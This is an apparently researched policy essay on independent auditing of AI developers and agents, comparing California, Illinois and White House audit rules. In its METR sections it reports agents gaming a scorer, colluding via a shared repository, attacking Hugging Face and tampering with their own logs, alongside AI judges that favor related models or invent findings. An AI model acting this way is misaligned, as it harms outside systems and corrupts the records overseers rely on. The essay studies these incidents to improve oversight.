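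Readers couldn't check much of the evidence, however. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. More access gave METR better grounds for its judgment, but the redactions made that judgment harder for anyone else to dispute.

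Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more private information and covers risks across the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

Anthropic has since improved access. In October, it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its risk team, according to a Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Few attestors in an open market could expect similar terms, especially if hundreds of them wanted to test the same agent.

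### METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Testing agents one at a time could not have shown what they would do together.

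Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they would cover and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not include whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any attestor that gets its logs from an operator could run a similar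 check. The check would be stronger if the attestor had its own record to compare, since OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts here.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained commands that differed from what the agent had run. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. An attestor that relies on logs should therefore prefer records the agent can't alter, such as those of the website it visited.

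METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Few attestors could have paid for that, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers generally are struggling with computing costs. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work, raising their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute over the three visits.

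METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgment when it drafted the report and negotiated redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Even an attestor that charges nothing can lose future access if it offends an operator who controls that access.

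### AI systems as attestors

The investigators had only six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the work to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that these AI analysts made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the inquiry couldn't have been done in six days without AI.

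The wording of the question also had a large effect on the results. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, put the share at about 50%. Two attestors using the same model on the same records could therefore publish very different figures if they worded the question differently.

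*R-Judge*, a 2024 benchmark by Yuan, He and colleagues, tested this more formally by asking 11 models to judge whether agents had acted safely in 569 records of their work. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 74% on a measure that penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms, and no other model did significantly better than guessing. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current accuracy, but METR's experience shows that analysis of long, complicated records is still unreliable.

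In July 2026, Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering records for an outside review by METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

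Even a very accurate judge creates a lot of work at that scale. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have 9,200 false alarms to check, which would take about 1,500 hours at ten minutes each. Missed violations also weaken a clean record. If the judge catches a share *d* of violations, *n* clean tests rule out failure rates above about 3/(*dn*) instead of 3/*n*, so a judge that misses half of them doubles the number of tests needed to reach the same bound.

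METR's analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also made up about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

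METR saw no specific evidence that the analysts were lying, though it isn't confident that it would have noticed. Poor judgment could explain the leniency just as well as favoritism could. The inquiry had no comparable results from an unrelated model, so its findings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Controlled studies have found favoritism in AI judges. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to be better or worse at recognizing their own writing. Models that recognized their writing better favored it more. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges also favor other models that make mistakes similar to their own. Models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, so a judge from a different company may still not give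 an independent opinion.

AI judges can still be more accurate than a hurried person. When peralice first skimmed the work that automated graders had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the graders seemed wrong. peralice then looked more closely and found that they were right, because Fable had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

An attestor could test whether its judge model favors related models by planting known violations in transcripts from related and unrelated models. If the judge missed 20% of the violations in the related models' transcripts and 10% of those in the others, the attestor would need about 200 planted violations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

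## Rules and proposals for AI auditors, compared with the evidence

Attestors could run all these tests honestly and still change nothing, because operators don't have to hire them and can ignore their findings. In 2026, California, Illinois and the White House tried to decide who may audit AI companies and on what terms. Their rules mostly concern the developers of the largest models, so they only partly apply to the agents that customers and websites deal with.

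### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wanted, such as a limit on how often shopping agents mislead customers. It would license private regulators that could achieve those results and require companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew licenses from those that failed.

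Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialized knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose that private regulators compete for clients, as attestors would in an open market, but that governments license these regulators and require AI companies to buy their services.

Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. New York's garages had licenses, fixed prices and thousands of official audits a year, and they still passed more cars when they had more rivals. A government could prevent this only if it measured results itself. It could measure compliance with robots.txt by running its own test websites, but it couldn't measure how well regulators prevent rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator might have a perfect record for years before the first one.

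*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how governments could pay private regulators and warns against paying them only for catching unsafe behavior. Companies would respond to a vigilant regulator by behaving safely, and the regulator would then earn nothing and have no reason to stay vigilant. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behavior they should have caught.

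Under an early draft of a California bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications for three years at a time. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise.

That presumption would have made a false pass very valuable. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of facing a $100 million lawsuit, and a certificate cuts its chance of losing from 50% to 30%. The certificate is worth $1 million a year, over a hundred times the $9,000 that the attestor in the earlier example would refuse. Lawmakers dropped the certificates and the presumption.

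### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

SB 813 gives a state body, the Government Operations Agency, until January 1, 2028, to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but bars payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verification organizations over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor work.

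Nobody has to hire an auditor. If an AI system harms somebody and the case goes to court, an audit under these standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The developer can cite a good audit in its defense, and the victim can argue that the audit was careless.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law must first join a public registry. An attestor that only checked whether a crawler obeyed robots.txt would probably not be covered, since it wouldn't be examining internal controls.

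The statute, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, has several useful rules:

- Auditors can't assess systems they helped to design or run.
- A person who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company can't audit it for the next 12 months.
- Reports must list what the auditor didn't examine and any important evidence it couldn't get.
- Auditors must keep the documents behind their conclusions for at least ten years.
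- Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, and audit firms can't punish employees who do so.

The report goes to the company that ordered it, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The legislature also weakened an earlier version's rule that barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars people from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so they may start negotiating the day after they finish.

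Auditors don't have to pass a competence test to join the registry. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their profession's existing rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The accusations against Delve concerned audits by accounting firms, so those rules don't guarantee careful work.

*SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several state bills that at some stage required independent audits. None had become law with that requirement intact. Business groups had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common standards and too few resources. Those gaps are a good reason to set standards for auditors first, but few firms will train auditors if no one has to hire them.

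### Illinois requires yearly audits

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. From January 1, 2028, each must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has followed the plan and met the law's other planning and disclosure requirements.

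The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee may not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, even if the findings are bad.

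A developer could still conceal a problem under these rules. It could dismiss an auditor whose early questions were unwelcome, and the audit rules would not require it to disclose the unfinished audit. It can also redact trade secrets and security details, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the same redacted version as the public, so they may be no better able to judge whether the redactions were necessary.

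A developer may also forbid its auditor to take notes, make copies or keep materials. This protects secrets but makes the audit much harder to repeat. It could also make it harder for the auditor to use the same work to comply with California's AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep the documents supporting their conclusions.

Developers also write the plans that auditors check. The law specifies ten topics for the plan, including cybersecurity and the dangers of using models internally, but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. So an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a weak plan.

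The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million. The fines apply to developers that skip the audit, mislead the public or break their own plans. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

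Trump's AI accord with tech executives has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) explains that each company is to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether its systems for controlling and monitoring AI work as intended. The findings go to an independent committee of the company's own board.

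The accord itself set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed with a White House task force to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. The companies have until January 31, 2027, to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical controls. The auditors may therefore start work before their clients have decided what the controls should achieve, and they have no deadline for finishing.

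*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. Under the plan for outside review, however, each company hires its own auditor, and its rivals have no right to examine the evidence.

Desai (2026), who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The gap is real, although Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that required accreditation.

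The accord suggests that lawmakers might eventually turn these steps into law. A federal proposal had already gone further. In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft under which a federal center would license private auditors. According to the California committee's analysis, large developers would have to hire an auditor twice a year. The center would receive the results, refer possible violations to the attorney general and suspend auditors that broke the rules. This is fairly close to Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators, except that the auditors would check compliance with federal law instead of competing to design the rules.

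### Certificates for agents

A developer could pass every audit that Illinois requires while agents built on its model misbehaved. A shop that builds an agent on a rented model is the operator, but SB 315 doesn't cover the shop or require the developer's auditor to examine its agent. The White House accord does address conduct, since it calls for companies to make sure that their AI doesn't hack other systems "in unintended ways", but the outside auditor assesses the company's controls, not every agent that uses its models.

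California's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, and SB 813 refers to systems "in operation". An operator could therefore hire a designated organization to assess an agent, but nobody can force the operator to do so. In July, California's legislature was also considering two bills that would require companies to have the companion chatbots they run audited every year.

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for agents themselves. It comes from AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines certification with insurance against harm that agents cause. By November 2026, AIUC and the accountants' institute AICPA had announced a joint offering that pairs an AIUC-1 certificate with a SOC 2 examination of a company's security controls. According to Desai, the package includes quarterly technical tests of agents.

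Quarterly tests are clearly better than a certificate that lasts a year. If a harmful change is equally likely at any time, it lasts an average of six and a half weeks before the next quarterly test, compared with six months before the next yearly one. But an agent that changes every week has about 13 versions per quarter, and the test directly examines only one of them. An operator that knows the date can also prepare for the test.

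A retest can show that an agent has changed since the last test, but if the same attestor uses the same method, it will probably repeat its mistakes. AIUC-1 would provide stronger evidence if it also included back-checks, in which a different attestor repeats some tests without warning the operator or the original tester.

#### What insurance adds

Insurance can give somebody a financial reason to want accurate tests, as it did at Underwriters Laboratories. Suppose a policy covers an agent for $1 million, and a false pass raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 6%. The false pass costs whoever pays the claims an average of $50,000 a year, so an insurer that also ran the tests would have good reason to avoid it.

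The incentive is much weaker if the certifier earns a commission while another company pays the claims. If the certifier bore a tenth of the losses, the same false pass would cost it only $5,000, and it might earn more than that by keeping the customer. A relying party should therefore ask how much the certifier would lose.

Insurance also does little about harms too small to produce claims. If an agent misleads thousands of people and each loses $2, its operator may never face a lawsuit.

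### Proposals for more independent auditors

The laws in California and Illinois both let a company choose and pay its auditor. Several proposals would change at least one of these.

Anthropic published a framework in June that would require developers of advanced models to work with independent evaluators. The California committee quotes it at length. Evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. They would publish their own reviews, including whether they thought the public redactions were appropriate, and could criticize the developer's conduct during the review. The framework suggests funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund so that they don't depend financially on any one developer.

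If a developer can pick a friendly evaluator, the evaluator has reason to please the developer even when a pooled fund pays for the work. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, has proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors instead. Combined with a pooled fund, this would reproduce two parts of the Gujarat experiment: central payment and random assignment (if the clearinghouse drew names by lot).

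Assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer and one had a conflict of interest, the developer would have a 50% chance of guessing its auditor. The clearinghouse would also have to resist pressure over which audit firms it listed, particularly from the few companies whose fees supported it.

AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared minimum would help evaluators refuse bad terms, because a developer couldn't easily find another reputable evaluator that would accept them. But evaluators adopt the standard voluntarily, so a developer can still hire one outside the group.

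Better terms can improve assurance only to a limited extent today. With the access that SB 315 provides, a good auditor might get beyond the first of the four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* but still couldn't rule out significant deception by the developer.

### How the arrangements compare

| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | White House accord | Anthropic's framework |
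|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The developer | The company | The developer, possibly from a licensed list |
| Who pays | The company, regardless of the result under SB 813 | The developer, regardless of the result | The company that hires the auditor | Possibly government or a pooled fund |
| Back-checks | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not among the listed requirements |
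| Unfavorable results | Go to the company | The developer publishes a redacted report | Go to a board committee | The evaluator publishes a review |
| Disputes | Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct | No procedure for challenging an audit | No outside procedure | The evaluator can publicly disagree with the developer |
| Penalty for a bad auditor | Removal from the registry or loss of designation | None in the Act | None, because the accord is voluntary | Possibly loss of a license |
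| Who must act on the result | Nobody | The attorney general may seek a fine | The board, voluntarily | Anthropic's chief executive wants unsafe releases blocked |

#### Choice and payment

The bans on payment by result prevent only the crudest kind of bribe. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to it today. If it expects the developer to keep hiring it, that future business is worth $1.8 million. The developer can end that business after a harsh report without breaking any rule about payment. Under the old system, Gujarat's plants had similar power over their auditors, who passed most violations.

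Frontier auditing also has very few customers. An auditor whose only clients were two of the accord's six signatories, each paying the same fees, would depend on each for half its income and might be as lenient with them as Andersen's Houston office was with Enron. Laboratory experiments suggest that auditors behave better when investors or regulators choose them. This supports a clearinghouse, or at least a rule that someone other than the developer must approve a change of auditor.

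#### Back-checks

The lack of back-checks is the biggest gap in the table. AB 1405's record-keeping would make back-checks easier, but somebody would still have to carry them out.

The researchers in Gujarat could estimate how often auditors were wrong because they compared readings from hundreds of plants. A handful of frontier developers would produce too few audits for such an estimate. A state could instead send a second team to recheck a random sample of findings within each audit, such as whether the developer ran a safety test on the date it claimed. If a tenth of the findings were false, rechecking 30 would give a 96% chance of catching at least one false finding.

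Illinois already requires large frontier developers to share the cost of administering the Act. The state could also charge them for back-checks if the legislature gave its agency the authority and access to perform them. Inspecting audit firms' working papers, as the PCAOB does, would be cheaper but weaker.

#### Publication and disputes

Illinois's publication rules are much better than California's. A public archive of Illinois audit reports would let anyone look for copied conclusions like those DeepDelver alleged. The archive would be more useful if developers also had to announce each audit when it began.

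Outsiders have little power to challenge a finding under any of these rules. Members of the public can report a serious AI safety incident to Illinois, and the state may review their reports. In California, they can complain about an auditor. Neither procedure lets a website owner whose logs contradict a finding require the auditor to respond. Other people can often observe what an agent does, so giving them a right to attach a reply to the published report would add useful evidence at little cost.

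#### Penalties for auditors

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that auditors risk their reputations, and cites Andersen's collapse as evidence that one fraud can destroy a firm. However, the risk of such a collapse did not keep Andersen honest.

A fine can strengthen an attestor's weak incentive to refuse bribes. In the earlier example, an attestor with a 10% chance of discovery would refuse a bribe of up to $9,000. If discovery also brought a $1 million fine, the limit would rise to $109,000.

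The same fine could drive honest attestors out of business. If each had a 2% chance per period of being punished for an honest mistake, its expected fine would be $20,000 a period, twice its profit of $10,000. Those that stayed would protect themselves by failing many good agents. A large penalty should therefore apply only to attestors that lied or skipped work they claimed to have done. A regulator can prove this much more easily if it has their records.

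The companies that opposed California's audit requirements also asked that auditors face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. Whether that helps the public depends on who can sue. A developer has good reason to sue over a leaked secret or an unfair criticism, but it won't complain about an audit that wrongly passes its system. SB 813 and AB 1405 don't give victims a specific right to sue an auditor, and the Illinois Act creates no right for private citizens to sue.

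#### Who must act

Browsers enforced their decisions about certificate issuers by rejecting their certificates. Illinois's SB 315 provides for fines but doesn't let the state's attorney general block a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a regulator modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

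The power to block models would also make false passes more tempting. If a six-month block cost a developer $1 billion, a pass would be worth more than almost any auditor's reputation. A government that used audits to block models would need back-checks even more than Illinois does.

Gatekeepers may be able to act sooner on agents, because a website, an app store or a large corporate customer can refuse an agent without waiting for a new law. State agencies could do the same by buying only audited systems, although SB 813 doesn't require them to.

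### Objections about cost, speed and secrecy

Registering auditors costs money before any audits take place. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the Government Operations Agency's estimate that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the final version cost the same and 50 auditors covered the full amount through equal fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Many specialists could not afford that, though large accounting firms could. The legislature could keep fees affordable for specialists by paying part of the cost from general taxes.

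Audits are easier to justify for frontier developers. Even a $5 million audit would cost a company above Illinois's threshold no more than 1% of its revenue. A small business that runs a shopping agent couldn't pay nearly that much, so a rule for operators would need to rely on cheap automated tests and reserve detailed audits for agents that could do serious harm.

Technology companies also worry about paying for several incompatible audits. TechNet, a trade group, pointed the California committee to separate plans in Ohio and Connecticut. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing. The final laws partly address this concern. California's agency must avoid duplicate work where practicable, including by accepting audits prepared for similar requirements. A developer can comply with Illinois's law by following a federal rule that the state recognizes as equivalent, if the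 rule also requires independent audits.

The complaint about speed is harder to answer. Illinois's first audits won't begin until 2028, and California's registry may not open until 2029. AI companies will have released many generations of models by then. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that established standards bodies take years to reach agreement for good reason, and that the seven-member commission in an earlier version of SB 813 couldn't have the necessary expertise. Lawmakers replaced the commission with working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

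Supporters of SB 813 reply that an agency can revise its standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute. That is true, but revising the standards often won't keep a yearly audit up to date. Auditing a company's controls helps, because its procedures for approving changes usually last longer than any one version of a model. An audit could establish that a developer tests every new version before release, and automated tests could then check each version.

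Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details from a report, because an unredacted version might help criminals steal a model or competitors copy it. But they may also withhold details that are only embarrassing, and readers of a redacted report, such as METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, can't tell why details were removed.

Letting evaluators comment publicly on redactions, as Anthropic's framework proposes, would discourage the least defensible ones. A stronger safeguard would be to give a regulator the full report and let it order the release of anything withheld without good reason. The regulator would then hold a valuable collection of secrets and need excellent security. It could reduce the risk of a leak by reading the most sensitive parts at the developer's office, as Illinois lets developers require of their auditors.
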